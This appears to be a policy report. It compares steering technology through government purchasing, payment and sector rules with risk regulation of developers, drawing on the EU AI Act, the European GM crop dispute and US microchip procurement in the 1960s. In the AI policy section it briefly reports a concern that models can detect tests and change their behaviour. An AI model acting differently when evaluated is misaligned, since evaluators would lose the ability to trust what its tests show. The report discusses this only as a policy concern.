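# Steering a New Technology Through Government Purchasing and Other Downstream Policy, Compared With Risk Regulation of Its Developers

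## What it means to steer a technology, and with which tools

Governments can influence what people do with a technology without regulating the firms that make it. They buy equipment and software on a very large scale, pay for services that private firms deliver to citizens, and write rules for particular fields such as medicine or policing. These actions affect which products a firm can expect to sell, and so which it develops. The more familiar way to govern a risky technology is to put safety duties on its makers.

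Two measures on artificial intelligence (AI) show the difference between regulating a technology's risks and steering the technology. *Article 55* of the EU AI Act, in force since August 2025, covers makers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and on which other firms build applications. If such a model carries "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm because of its reach or abilities, its maker must evaluate it and let testers try to provoke it into dangerous behaviour. This duty limits harm, and it is the same whether the model is later used to write advertisements or to read X-rays. The second measure is a hypothetical offer by a national health service to pay for AI software only if the software prevents illness. The offer makes no model safer, but a start-up that could build either billing software or software for spotting patients at risk of a stroke would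 have a reason to build the stroke software.

### Direction and speed

The direction of a technology means the uses, designs and goals that attract investment and development. Its speed is how fast it advances, whatever it is for. In *Distorted Innovation*, the economist Acemoglu (2023) illustrates direction with the chemistry of Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch, which led in the early twentieth century to both synthetic fertiliser and the large-scale production of more powerful explosives. More money for chemists would presumably have brought both sooner. A policy on direction would have aimed for more fertiliser and fewer explosives.

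Some proposals for AI concern only how fast it advances. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a regulator who caps how fast a firm may advance a technology, on the assumption that society learns about the dangers partly by using the technology and partly by waiting. The paper proves that an adaptive cap is robust to how the firm learns and what it prefers. Such a cap would slow medical and military uses alike.

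The market can steer private investment away from what is most useful to society. Acemoglu notes that Americans spent about $10 billion a year on antibiotics in the 2010s and more than $30 billion on dietary supplements, although no well-established studies show that the supplements work. He gives several reasons why investment can go astray and concentrates on two that economists can in principle measure. First, prices leave out some harms and benefits, such as the damage done by carbon emissions, which nobody pays for. Second, firms put too much effort into fields with high markups, where products sell for far more than they cost to make. In medicine, this appears to favour late-stage cures over prevention. The melanoma drug Yervoy, approved in 2011, sold for $120,000 per course of treatment and extended life by about four months. A health service that paid well for prevention would help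 counter this bias.

Economists disagree about whether governments should try to steer technology. Many think that once the state has paid for basic research, markets direct further effort best, and they can point to a long record of officials backing the wrong industries. Others think the state can innovate as well as private firms do. Acemoglu takes a middle position. He would leave experiment and invention to firms and have the state correct only the distortions it can measure, which does not require officials to know which invention will succeed. His estimates for automation, health care and energy suggest large distortions, though he describes the attempt to quantify them as preliminary.

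The distinction matters for public purchasing because a buyer can ask for a result or a design. A health service that pays for each stroke avoided needs to know what a stroke costs. If it orders a particular kind of scanner software instead, it risks choosing the wrong design, as critics of state direction warn.

Steering also has limits even when officials judge well. Korinek and Stiglitz (2026), in *Steering Technological Progress*, ask how far governments should guide innovation such as AI towards creating more and better-paid work. In their model, the gains from steering are greater where social safety nets work badly. Those gains rise at first as technology lowers the value of labour, but past a threshold they fall, and redistributing income becomes the better policy.

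### Two meanings of "upstream"

Writers on technology policy use "upstream" in two senses that do not match, and the difference causes real confusion.

In studies of science and society, "downstream" refers to time. Wilsdon and Willis (2004), in *See-through science*, a pamphlet for the British think tank Demos, argued that public debate about a new technology should happen upstream, meaning early in research, while its uses are still open. They wanted the public to be able to ask who owns a technology, who benefits from it and what purposes it will serve. They thought debate usually came later, after officials had narrowed it to whether the product was safe. The British government adopted the same terms in its science strategy, which Wilsdon and Willis quote, saying it wanted debate to take place upstream and "not 'downstream' where technologies are waiting to be exploited".

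In this way of thinking, questions about purpose and gain are front-end, and questions about harm from a finished product are back-end. The claim that risk regulation comes too late because it is a back-end response developed in the dispute over genetically modified crops.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich democracies, still uses "upstream" to mean early in a technology's development. Its *Emerging technology governance* (2023) describes upstream governance as a move away from "exclusively managing the risks" and towards taking part in the innovation process. It also describes the Collingridge dilemma. A government that acts early may constrain a technology too much, since nobody yet knows what it will become, but by the time the effects are clear, changing course can be expensive or impossible.

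Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, call one organisation "upstream" of another if it provides inputs that materially enable the other's AI work. The position is relative, so a model developer is downstream of the chip maker and upstream of the firm that builds an app on the model. From here on, this report uses the word in that sense and takes the maker of the general technology as the reference point. An upstream rule binds that maker, for instance the developer of an AI model. Downstream policy acts on those who buy, apply, pay for or use the technology.

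A measure can be upstream in the chain but downstream in time, or the reverse. When a government promises to buy a vaccine that nobody has yet invented, it acts as a buyer, at the far end of the chain, but very early in time. The European testing duty falls on the model's maker, near the top of the chain, but comes late in the life of the product. *Recital 114*, on the European Commission's site, asks for evaluations "in particular prior to its first placing on the market", and by that point the developer has already chosen what to build. The complaint about lateness therefore does not automatically count for or against downstream policy, because it depends on when the particular measure takes effect.

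### The chain from chip to patient

A hospital that uses AI to read scans relies on a chain of companies. At the top, firms such as Nvidia design chips and firms such as TSMC manufacture them. Cloud companies fill data centres with those chips and rent out the computing power. A model developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind uses that computing power to train a general model, and an application firm adapts the model to read scans. The hospital buys the application, a doctor uses it, and an insurer may pay. The patient, at the end of the chain, has chosen none of these products but bears the consequences if the reading is wrong.

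Cen and colleagues began with 36 model developers and used more than 13,000 public documents about them and their partners to trace links among about 9,700 organisations. Many of these hold several positions at once, so a real chain is not a simple sequence. A cloud company may train its own models and also sell applications, and public bodies appear as funders, regulators and customers.

AI, like electricity and the microchip, is a general-purpose technology. It has many uses across the economy, which makes it hard to choose where to act. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) call the original developers a sensible starting point because they are generally well resourced and able to take effective measures. The firms that modify their models are numerous, varied and spread across the world, so a single set of rules would fit them badly. Yet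 modifications can undo a developer's safeguards, and the developer is unlikely to foresee them all.

Those who deploy and use a model know more about its uses than its developer does. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), deployers adapt the model in the settings where harm occurs, and users understand best what they will do with it, though both may be unaware of weaknesses that arose earlier in the supply chain. The same applies to benefits. A hospital can judge better than a model developer which software would help its patients, and its budget gives it some means of getting that software made.

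### The tools

Risk regulation identifies possible harms of a product or activity and requires someone to prevent or reduce them. Most of the tools below are instead demand-side measures, which change what customers want or can pay for, whereas a research grant changes what inventors can afford to attempt. The most direct demand-side measure is public procurement, the purchase of goods, works and services by public bodies.

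| Tool | How it works | Where it acts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purchase specification | A public buyer states what the product must be or do and rejects bids that fall short | On the product, through the firm that sells it |
| Purchase condition | A public buyer makes the contract depend on conduct, such as how the seller handles data | On the seller, and on the model developer if the seller passes the terms up the chain |
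| Promise to buy | A government commits itself to buying a product that does not yet exist, once someone supplies it | On firms deciding what to develop |
| Public payment rule | A public insurer decides which services it pays for, and how much | On hospitals and doctors, who then choose products |
| Sector rule | A regulator sets what people in one field may or must do, whatever technology they use | On application firms and users in that field |
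| Adoption target | A government sets how many agencies, hospitals or households should use a technology by some date | On users, and through them on total sales |

The same contract often contains both specifications and conditions. "The software must give its answer within two seconds" is a specification, which an engineer can meet once. "The supplier may not train its models on our patients' records" is a condition, which binds the supplier for as long as the contract runs and may be hard for the buyer to check. A buyer can also encourage a feature without requiring it, by giving extra marks to bids that include it and letting price decide the rest. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) mentions the possibility of weighting bids for AI contracts by how far the product would complement human workers.

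A promise to buy helps when firms won't develop a product that no customer has asked for, and customers don't ask for it because it doesn't exist. Britain's prison service faced this problem on a small scale in the 2000s. It was buying around 60,000 foam mattresses and pillows a year and throwing away about 40,000, mostly into landfill. It announced that it wanted nearly all of them recycled or reused by 2012, described the result without prescribing a material, and offered to consider a contract in advance. More than 36 suppliers responded. An advance market commitment is a stricter, legally binding form of the promise, in which the government may top up the price that other customers pay instead of buying the product itself.

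A sector rule is the hardest of the six tools to classify, since many sector rules are risk regulation. A city that forbids its police to use facial recognition, for example, is limiting harm by acting on the user. The opening contrast between the European duty and the health service's offer therefore combined a difference in whom the measure acts on with a difference in what it is meant to achieve. Acemoglu counts regulation, along with market size and prices, among the forces that shape the direction of technology, so even a rule written only to prevent harm may move investment from one use to another.

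Taxes and research funding also affect a technology's direction. *From Firms to Computation* summarises Acemoglu's programme for AI, which would tax labour and capital equally, so that firms gain no tax advantage by replacing workers, and would direct research subsidies towards AI that complements workers. These measures change the cost of inventing and producing a technology, and are separate from public purchasing and rules on use.

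### How much governments buy, and what to ask of each case

Public procurement made up 12.7 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) and about 30 percent of total government spending across OECD countries in 2023, according to the OECD's *Size of public procurement*. Its share of GDP was 12.2 percent in 2019 and 13 percent in 2021, so it changed little during the pandemic. The World Bank puts worldwide procurement in 2018 at $11 trillion, or 12 percent of global GDP.

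According to Our World in Data's *Government procurement spending as share of GDP* (2026), the OECD's broad definition of procurement covers what governments buy for their own use and what they invest in roads, schools and hospitals. It also covers services that governments buy from private producers and supply to households, so the 12.7 percent already includes some of what the table above treats as public payment. The definition excludes purchases by public corporations.

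No single official has as much power over industry as this total suggests. Authorities below the national level made 62.5 percent of the purchases in 2023, according to the OECD, so the government as a customer is mostly many regions, cities and local bodies with their own budgets and priorities. The spending is also uneven across sectors. Health took 29.7 percent of it, or nearly 4 percent of GDP, and defence 9.9 percent. Government is the primary buyer in construction, health and education, according to the programme of the OECD's *2025 Global Public Procurement Forum* (2025). In markets where most customers are households or private firms, public orders may be too small for a supplier to notice.

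An assessment of any attempt at steering starts with the government share of demand, which is the share of the supplier's or the industry's sales that went to public buyers at the time. A supplier weighs those sales against the cost of changing its product, and may decline the contract if they are small. A large share may also shrink, since a young industry can begin with one public customer and later find thousands of private ones.

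The number of suppliers also affects how well a buyer can steer a technology. A buyer facing three firms can negotiate with each and see whether its terms have changed anything. When hundreds of firms innovate independently, the terms apply only to those that bid, and the rest keep developing what their other customers want. The number of firms can also vary along the supply chain, so a government may choose among dozens of application firms that all depend on the same few model developers.

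Researchers must also establish whether the change reached private customers, which is called spillover. A manufacturer with one production line may find it cheapest to sell everyone the government's version. Another may build a special version for the government and leave its other products unchanged, in which case the policy has improved the state's own equipment without redirecting the technology. Spillover is the hardest of these facts to prove, because a change that follows a government order may have happened anyway if private customers wanted the same feature.

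## Genetically modified crops and the argument that risk regulation comes too late

The case for steering technology through public purchasing rests partly on the complaint that risk regulation begins after firms have made the choices that matter. This complaint took shape in Europe's dispute over genetically modified (GM) crops, whose genes scientists have altered directly to give them a new property. Regulators asked whether each crop was safe, while much of the public also asked who needed the crops, who owned them and who would gain.

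### The dispute

By the mid-1980s, pesticide companies needed new products. Many of their existing ones had lost patent protection and were sold cheaply, and new chemicals that could compete with them were hard to find. GM crops offered a solution. Tait (2018), in *Risk Governance of Genetically Modified Crops in Europe*, describes this from the firms' side, in a case study that dates from 2009 and draws on interviews with people in industry and policy. Seed companies and food producers such as Unilever were also interested in GM crops, but over time they withdrew or reduced their involvement, and the pesticide companies developed the crops that suited their own business.

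The American firm Monsanto engineered crops to survive its weedkiller, glyphosate, so that farmers would buy both seed and spray from it. Crops that resisted insects and disease could have reduced spraying, which environmental groups might have welcomed. But such crops threatened the pesticide sales of most of the firms that could develop them. When these firms were told in the late 1980s that stressing lower pesticide use could win over the public, managers replied that their boards would not fund a technology that undermined existing products. They also found it awkward to praise a cut in pesticides after telling customers since the 1950s that pesticides were safe.

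European regulators built a new system for GM crops and assessed them case by case, while the United States used its existing rules for pesticides, food and feed. The firms developing the crops at first cooperated with the stricter European approach, expecting it to reassure the public and to loosen as evidence of safety accumulated. But opposition grew through the 1990s. Companies bought seed firms, often at inflated prices, and considered adding genes that would stop farmers from growing a new crop from saved seed, which campaigners called "terminator technology". Opponents believed a few multinationals were trying to take control of the world's food.

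Under this pressure the EU suspended approvals, and in 2001 it replaced its original directive with a more cautious one. The United States and its allies then brought a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO), presenting the European position as hostile to science. Felt, Wynne and colleagues (2007) call this portrayal a strategic misrepresentation in *Taking European Knowledge Society Seriously*. In 2006 a WTO panel found that the EU's delays had broken trade rules, without deciding whether GM crops were safe.

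The ruling changed little in European fields. The only GM crop to become established in the EU was an insect-resistant maize, grown mainly in Spain, and British farmers grew no GM crops commercially at the time of Tait's study. In the United States, a simpler and faster system helped companies bring GM crops into large-scale production, according to the International Risk Governance Council (IRGC, 2018). Many farmers elsewhere wanted to plant them but worried about losing European customers. Tait found that more than two decades of research had produced no well-supported evidence of harm to people or the environment. Even so, *New genomic techniques, old divides* (2024) describes the EU and British debate over newer ways of altering crops and animals as still at an impasse "rooted in risk".

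### What the public was asking

Scientists and officials often blamed opposition to GM crops on ignorance. In the 1990s the EU's Eurobarometer survey found that more than 30 percent of people appeared to believe that only GM tomatoes contain genes. Robert May, then the British government's chief scientific adviser, thought the public wrongly expected life to be free of risk.

The sociologist Brian Wynne accepted that people knew little genetics but denied that this explained their views. Wynne (2006), in *Public Engagement as a Means of Restoring Public Trust in Science*, cites fieldwork in which researchers asked open questions instead of using a fixed questionnaire. People generally assumed a new technology would bring surprises but did not conclude that it should stop. They wanted officials to admit that they could not predict everything and to plan for surprises. They also wanted a say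 in the purposes and interests behind the innovation. Wilsdon and Willis report a similar finding from Lancaster University research on attitudes to GM and information technology. Policymakers asked what the risks were, while the public also asked who would take charge if something unexpected happened and whether they could trust those people.

Tait interprets the same dispute as a conflict of ideologies, in which campaigners sustained a belief in dangers that the evidence did not support. Her interpretation and Wynne's both explain why more safety data failed to settle the dispute. The fieldwork gives good reason to think that many people cared about purpose and control, but open interviews show what worries people better than they show how many share each worry.

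### The argument, premise by premise

The argument that Wynne and others drew from GM crops has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Funders and firms set a technology's purposes early, usually without public debate.
2. Risk assessment examines the consequences of what they chose and takes the benefits for granted.
3. By the time assessors begin, so much investment depends on the choice that changing it is very expensive.
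4. Risk regulation therefore lets society accept or refuse a product, but gives it little say in whether firms should have developed a different one.

Felt and colleagues, an expert group that Wynne chaired for the European Commission, criticise officials for concentrating on "post-innovation, 'downstream' or output questions" and neglecting the needs and priorities that drive research. These could also be called back-end and front-end questions. In a paper on hydrogen energy, Wynne (2005) makes the related point that governments should build the likely response of householders, commuters and workers into "'front-end' policy design", before they settle on a policy. Wynne (2025) still calls for a move from risk assessment to questions about benefits and alternatives.

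The history of GM crops mostly supports the premise about purposes. The pesticide makers chose crop properties that fitted their existing business, and Tait thinks the priorities would have been different if food and seed companies had led. But she reports that in the early years the firms had no clear idea what the technology's benefits would be. Its purposes emerged over a decade of rivalry between companies. If a government had called a public debate in the early 1980s, it would have found few settled plans to discuss.

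Wynne points out that regulators assume a product has a benefit once a company applies to sell it. Felt and colleagues trace the broader approach to risk assessment to the "Red Book", a 1983 report by the US National Research Council, which separated the scientific assessment of risk from political decisions about managing it. They object that the assessment itself involves value judgements. For example, officials who judge a nuclear power station by a single figure, one accidental death a year for every million people exposed, have already decided that radioactive waste and plutonium do not count, and that they need not compare the station with other ways of producing the same electricity.

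Felt and colleagues also distinguish risk, where assessors know the possible harms and their probabilities, from ignorance, where nobody has yet thought of the harm. Assessors cannot estimate the probability of a harm they have not thought of, so officials who responded to fears of the unknown by repeating the results of risk assessments did not address those fears.

The premise about investment comes from David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the source of the dilemma that the OECD still uses. Collingridge argues that controlling a technology late is expensive because industries, users and laws have come to depend on it. The dilemma grew out of large-scale engineering, but *Open Engagement* notes that it had become increasingly relevant to the biosciences thirty years later.

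Britain held its official public debate on GM crops, "GM Nation?", in 2003. According to Wilsdon and Willis, critics complained that it came too late to influence the direction of research or the commitments of the main companies. By then the firms had spent well over a decade developing the crops and had paid heavily for seed businesses.

Collingridge's dilemma also counts against acting early, since early decisions rest on very little knowledge. Defenders of the argument can reply that some facts about a technology's purpose are known long before its harms. In the late 1980s, nobody could predict how a herbicide-resistant crop would affect wildlife over twenty years, but it was already clear that a weedkiller company was designing seed to go with its weedkiller. This reply works better for ownership and intention than for who gains, which depends on how prices and markets develop.

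The lock-in was also incomplete, since Europe refused most of the crops despite the investment. But the refusal did not produce a better crop, which is the core of Wynne's complaint. He wanted room to negotiate over alternatives and over the conditions under which people might accept a technology they would otherwise reject.

### Risk rules can set direction themselves

The argument is weakest in assuming that risk regulation comes late. For GM crops, the most important regulatory decision came in the 1980s, before any crop was close to market. Regulators could treat the crops as new plant varieties or as something more like new pesticides, and they chose the pesticide model. According to Tait, this favoured the agrochemical industry, while rules for plant varieties would have favoured seed and food companies. Tait also says the choice partly reflected agrochemical firms' existing lead in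 the field, which it probably then strengthened.

In the late 1980s, Tait and a colleague asked a regulator, off the record, whether he realised that the choice would help large multinationals and put smaller, perhaps more innovative seed companies at a disadvantage. He thought this was a good thing, because a small company could not afford to clean up if something went wrong.

Approval costs can influence which crops are developed, as well as which firms develop them, even when the regulator never considers what a crop is for. Suppose approval costs €30 million. A crop planted on ten million hectares has to earn back €3 a hectare, while a crop planted on ten thousand hectares has to earn back €3,000. A company facing these figures will work on maize or soya rather than minor vegetables, even if the vegetables would do more good.

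The effect can begin before researchers apply for anything. Tait quotes scientists and managers in newer fields such as nanotechnology who were shaping their research so as "not to attract the attention of the regulators or the public". IRGC adds that regulation makes development take longer, which gives the public and interest groups more chances to intervene before a product reaches the market.

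These facts weaken the claim about timing, but much of the complaint is still valid. The officials who chose the pesticide model were setting a safety rule, and their choice also influenced which companies would control the technology. This suggests that regulators should examine how a risk rule will affect the direction of investment before they adopt it.

### Asking about purposes earlier, and the objections

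Felt and colleagues recommended structured appraisal of the benefits that promoters promise, alongside the risks. Other writers developed the idea under the name responsible innovation. Owen, Macnaghten and Stilgoe (2012), in *Responsible Research and Innovation*, want societies to ask what they want science and innovation to do, as well as what they don't, while they can still change course. One of their examples is the Alzheimer's Society in Britain, where a network of about 200 carers and people with dementia helps to set research priorities and sits on the panels that select grants, so the people whom the research should serve influence its purpose before the work starts.

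Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten (2013), in *Developing a framework for responsible innovation*, divide responsible innovation into anticipation, reflexivity, inclusion and responsiveness. They say researchers should think ahead about where their work might lead, examine their own assumptions, involve other people, and be able to change direction as a result. The framework grew partly out of a publicly funded British project on geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate.

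Deciding whose purposes should count is hard. Owen and colleagues describe a proposal by René von Schomberg, a European Commission official, to take these purposes from the goals in the EU's founding treaties, such as economic growth and environmental quality. They observe that some of these goals conflict directly.

Tait thinks public engagement is more likely to inflame a dispute of this kind than to settle it. When people disagree over interests, she argues, information and compensation can bring them together. When they disagree over ideology, they treat information as propaganda and compensation as bribery, and concessions lead to larger demands. The Innogen Centre (2010), summarising her case, adds that decisions will shift with public opinion and the latest media campaign, and asks when one group's values should be allowed to restrict the choices of others. A farmer who wants to plant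 a safe GM crop has a fair claim against neighbours who merely dislike the company that sells it.

Tait concedes that earlier and better engagement might have weakened the more strident groups and made the conflict easier to manage. Wilsdon and Willis compare the GM debate with the British debate about human embryology, which began in the 1980s and kept pace with the science. Many people think it worked where the GM debate failed. Starting early may have helped, but the comparison cannot isolate its effect, because patients could also see what embryo research was for.

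Starting early also does not guarantee that anyone will discuss what a technology is for. In 1973, when genetic engineering was very new, a committee of American scientists under Paul Berg concentrated on the dangers of combining DNA from different organisms, and called for a voluntary halt to some experiments. Levidow (2022) finds that later public participation exercises helped hold governments to account for their regulatory criteria, but not for innovation choices. Wynne had the same objection to the British government's promise of "upstream" debate. Ministers offered the public a discussion of impacts, and wanted it partly so that scepticism would not hold technologies back.

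Another objection is that harm matters whatever a technology's purpose. A poisonous crop injures the people who eat it, whether a charity bred it to feed the hungry or a company bred it for profit. Somebody has to test crops for poison, and debating who owns them can't replace those tests. Felt and colleagues do not propose to abandon them. Purpose does affect how much risk is worth taking, since a patient may accept a side effect from a cancer drug that nobody would accept from a sweetener. But it doesn't help measure the risk, and it cannot justify imposing a serious danger on people who don't benefit.

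### Direction, acceleration and safety in AI policy

The economist Mariana Mazzucato has long argued that governments should shape markets towards public goals, not just step in when they fail. She and her co-authors have extended this argument to AI, saying that a government that only corrects harms lets private firms decide what the technology is for.

The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a progressive British think tank, has developed a similar position into a programme. In *Acceleration is not a strategy*, Powell and Jung (2026) distinguish three approaches. Acceleration means expanding the AI sector and speeding up the use of AI. Safety and governance means avoiding clearly defined risks, for example through testing and regulation. They favour the third, "AI directionism", in which governments put as much effort into shaping AI towards public value as into growing the industry.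 They argue that Britain and the EU moved from safety towards acceleration between 2023 and 2025 and largely skipped direction. Britain, for instance, launched a £2 billion plan for computing power in the summer of 2025, around the time it shelved a promised AI bill.

Their proposals fall into four areas:

- **Uses.** Governments would place AI engineers in schools, hospitals and local councils to find out where the technology helps, and would use procurement and regulation to create demand for valuable applications.
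- **Adoption.** They would fix the practical obstacles in each sector, such as missing community health services or uncertainty over who is liable when AI makes a mistake.
- **Market power.** They would enforce competition law against the largest technology companies and support alternatives such as open-source models.
- **Gains.** They would change taxes and subsidies that reward firms for replacing workers, and could give citizens a stake in AI profits through public funds.

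The case for intervention rests partly on IPPR's database of AI firms, which suggests that most applications target general process improvements and few address specific problems in particular sectors. Powell and Jung expect the market to fill some of these gaps eventually, but not those where public value is high and the financial return is low.

Powell and Jung propose direction in addition to safety and governance, which they call "essential" and want governments to do more of. They warn that testing is getting harder because models can detect a test and change their behaviour. They still consider safety and governance "not enough", because some risk will always remain and people will accept it only if they can see what AI is for. The GM case gives this some support, since evidence of safety did little to persuade people who saw no benefit to themselves. But the reasoning is also close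 to the official attitude that Wynne criticised, because they value public purpose partly as a way to stop opposition from hardening. A government could meet that aim with a few popular showcase projects. Powell and Jung would reject that, and they criticise existing schemes for being small and for tasks as modest as converting text to British spelling.

They suggest that governments require independent audits of high-risk AI products, which would make the products safer and also steer innovation by creating a market for auditing technology. They compare this with Britain's zero emission vehicle mandate, which pushes manufacturers to develop cars with no exhaust emissions by requiring that such cars make up a rising share of new ones. As with the GM approval rules, a requirement to limit harm changes which inventions are profitable, and a government can choose the requirement with that effect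 in mind.

### How a purchase can answer a front-end question

A public buyer is near the end of the AI supply chain, but it can decide what a product is for before anyone builds it. If a health service announces that it will pay for software that reduces hospital admissions among elderly people, it has said who needs the technology, what it should achieve and which patients should benefit. Firms that want the money then invest in software for that purpose. A risk assessor who examines the finished software may find that it misses some patients or leaks their data, but has no power to ask why the firm didn't build something else.

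Timing matters because if the health service buys a licence for a product already on sale, it accepts a purpose that the seller chose earlier. Its purchase is then as much a back-end decision as a safety test is. Powell and Jung say governments mostly buy AI this way today, in fragmented, cautious orders for standard software and hardware. They want contracts that specify outcomes, and a central office that combines demand from many departments so that a supplier can expect enough sales to justify development. They admit that governments have very little capacity to buy new technology the way they propose.

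AI leaves more room for such purchases than GM crops did. Monsanto fixed the purpose of its glyphosate-resistant seed at the design stage, and no farmer could make the seed drought-resistant instead. A general-purpose model can support thousands of applications that nobody has yet developed. Its developer has already chosen its training data, abilities and price, and a hospital's contract will rarely change those choices. But other firms decide what to build with the model, so the choice between software that prevents illness and software that speeds up billing may still be open years after its release.

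The same feature limits how much purchasing can reduce harm. A model that can help criminals break into computer systems keeps that ability whether a hospital or an advertising agency buys the application, and the hospital's contract does not bind the model's other users. Duties on the developer, such as the testing rules in the EU AI Act, apply before the model reaches any user.

Buying for an outcome also does not make the choice democratic, because the official who writes the specification may never ask the patients who will live with the result. Powell and Jung would have engineers and professionals in each service identify the needs, and would have the public deliberate before the government expands a project. Without a step like this, the power to decide what the technology is for passes from the private firm to the public buyer, and patients have no more say than before.

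## American government purchases of microchips and network software

In the early 1960s the American government did roughly what Powell and Jung ask of governments today. It ordered integrated circuits, or microchips, in large enough numbers to justify developing them, when the product was new and private customers saw little use for it. Chips then spread through the economy. From 1990 the government required its agencies to buy computer networks that followed a set of international standards called OSI, but the standards failed even in those agencies.

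### What Minuteman and Apollo needed

Military electronics in the 1950s kept breaking down. *Anteing Up* (Slomovic 1988), a case study written at the RAND Corporation, cites a 1952 finding that 60 percent of the Navy's electronic equipment did not work satisfactorily because of faulty vacuum tubes, the glass devices that then amplified and switched signals. The transistor, which Bell Laboratories invented in 1947 for the telephone network, was sturdier. But equipment became more complex faster than its parts became more reliable, and a machine with thousands of parts and joints fails often even when each part is good. The B-58 bomber carried twelve times as many active electronic components as the B-17 of the Second World War, according to *Integrated Circuits Come of Age*, an Air Force Systems Command report from about 1965.

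An integrated circuit removes most of the joints, because the manufacturer forms several transistors and other components in a single piece of semiconductor. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated one in 1958, and in 1959 Robert Noyce of Fairchild devised one that factories could mass-produce. According to the Computer History Museum's *1962*, the first chips were slow, held only a handful of components and cost many times as much as the transistors they replaced. IBM, then the largest private buyer of semiconductors, chose not to use them in its new 360 series of computers.

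Two government programmes had reasons to buy microchips despite their price. The Air Force wanted its Minuteman II nuclear missile to fly further without carrying less or becoming less reliable. Developing a new propulsion system would have been slow and expensive, so the engineers made the guidance electronics smaller and lighter instead. In 1962 Texas Instruments won a contract to design 22 custom circuits for the missile. In the same year NASA announced that the computer guiding the Apollo spacecraft would use chips. That computer had to be light and use little power, and a failure could kill the crew. Each computer contained about 4,000 chips, and the programme bought some 200,000 at $20 to $30 apiece. For an office-machine maker, a chip was a bad bargain compared with a few transistors, but NASA and the Air Force had to weigh its price against the cost of a heavier or less reliable spacecraft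 or missile.

### How prices fell

In 1971 the economist John Tilton estimated the government's share of chip sales, and Richard Levin reprinted the figures in 1982. The average prices below come from an industry yearbook, as reported in *New Industries*, a chapter in a 1976 book by Eli Ginzberg and colleagues on the economic effects of large public programmes.

| Year | Total US chip sales ($ million) | Sales to federal government ($ million) | Government share | Average price per chip |
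| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1962 | 4 | 4 | 100% | $50.00 |
| 1963 | 16 | 15 | 94% | about $31 |
| 1964 | 41 | 35 | 85% | $18.50 |
| 1965 | 79 | 57 | 72% | $8.33 |
| 1966 | 148 | 78 | 53% | $5.05 |
| 1967 | 228 | 98 | 43% | $3.32 |
| 1968 | 312 | 115 | 37% | $2.33 |

The government figures for 1962 to 1964 are Tilton's estimates, and other series differ. Mowery (2011), in *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software*, reproduces one that puts the government share at 55 percent in 1965. Both series show the same decline in the government's share. The share fell because private demand grew much faster than federal spending on chips, which itself rose almost thirtyfold over the period.

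Chip makers' costs fell as they gained production experience. Tilton found a drop of 20 to 30 percent each time a firm's cumulative output doubled, and the table is consistent with this. Dividing sales by price gives about 80,000 chips in 1962, 134 million in 1968 and roughly 240 million over the whole period. That total is between eleven and twelve doublings of the 1962 output, over which the price fell from $50 to $2.33, or about 23 percent per doubling. Competition will also have lowered prices by squeezing profits, but volume could account for most of the fall. Federal buyers paid for $54 million of the first $61 million of chips, so they financed the most expensive part of the learning.

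Popular accounts tend to credit the Moon programme in particular. FedTech's *How Government Helped Spur Microchip Industry* (2018) repeats a claim, which looks too high, that NASA was buying 60 percent of American chips by the mid-1960s. The 200,000 Apollo chips cost $4 million to $6 million, at most a tenth of the industry's sales from 1962 to 1964, and by 1965 Minuteman had overtaken Apollo as the largest single consumer.

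Apollo's buyers strongly influenced chip quality. *A Case History of the AGC Integrated Logic Circuits* (Hall, 1965) describes how the designers built all the computer's logic from one simple chip, a gate that gives a signal only when none of its three inputs is on. This took a few more chips than a mixture of types, but it let several manufacturers make interchangeable copies and compete for orders, and it let engineers learn how one part failed from a very large number of examples. The engineers stress-tested every delivery, analysed each chip that failed, and accepted or rejected the whole lot according to the number and kind of failures. Hanley, Partridge and Hall (1965) point out that this gave the supplier an incentive to remove the causes of failure.

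Civilian products soon benefited, beginning with a Zenith hearing aid whose chip derived from one for a NASA satellite. By 1969, according to the data Mowery uses, computer makers were buying 44 percent of American chips and the government 36 percent. Slomovic says that firms sometimes sold military devices directly to civilian customers, but more often designed new chips for those customers using what they had learned from military production. *New Industries* cites a professor of computer engineering who said that Apollo also made managers more willing to let computers control things such as oil refineries, though this is one person's impression.

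The purchases' effect on the direction of the technology is less clear than their effect on its speed. Slomovic thinks telephone companies and computer makers would probably have needed chips eventually, in which case the government may only have brought the industry forward by a few years. The best evidence for an effect on direction is the shift from germanium to silicon. Early transistors used germanium, but the armed forces needed devices that worked over a wider range of temperatures and became a major source of demand for silicon. Silicon later proved better suited to integrated circuits as well, and its production overtook germanium's in 1966. Even here, the military requirement pushed firms towards something civilian customers would later want too, which made spillover easy.

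### Purchases and research contracts

The armed services also paid for research into smaller electronics, and each backed a different design. The Army spent $26 million between 1957 and 1963 on the Micromodule, an assembly of very small, separate parts. The Navy supported circuits made from thin films on an inactive base. The Air Force preferred "molecular electronics", in which a solid block would perform the function of a circuit without having sections that matched the circuit's individual parts. The integrated circuit did not fit any of these programmes. Kilby developed it without government money, though he knew the government was interested.

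Air Force Systems Command gives the Air Force more credit, describing the chip as the first practical result of the Air Force's own concept. But its report was partly an advertisement for its management, and Kilby had a working circuit before the Air Force gave Texas Instruments a $1.15 million contract to develop the idea. Slomovic also quotes a 1977 report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which concluded that defence research projects had directly produced almost none of the major semiconductor innovations.

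Research and development money was more useful once an invention existed. In 1956 the Army committed $14 million to improving transistor production. It paid twelve firms for engineering work, and the firms supplied the equipment and factory space. *New Industries* reports that the contracts covered thirty types of transistor, each to be made on a production line with a capacity of about 3,000 a month. The program greatly expanded American capacity to make transistors before the microchip arrived.

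Purchases gave firms a reason to invest their own money. Mowery compares the prospect of a large military order to a prize, which Texas Instruments tried to win by developing a product at its own expense. Federal research money went mainly to established electronics companies, but the armed services were willing to buy from a newcomer whose product worked. In 1959 new semiconductor firms received only 22 percent of federal research contracts but made 63 percent of the industry's sales.

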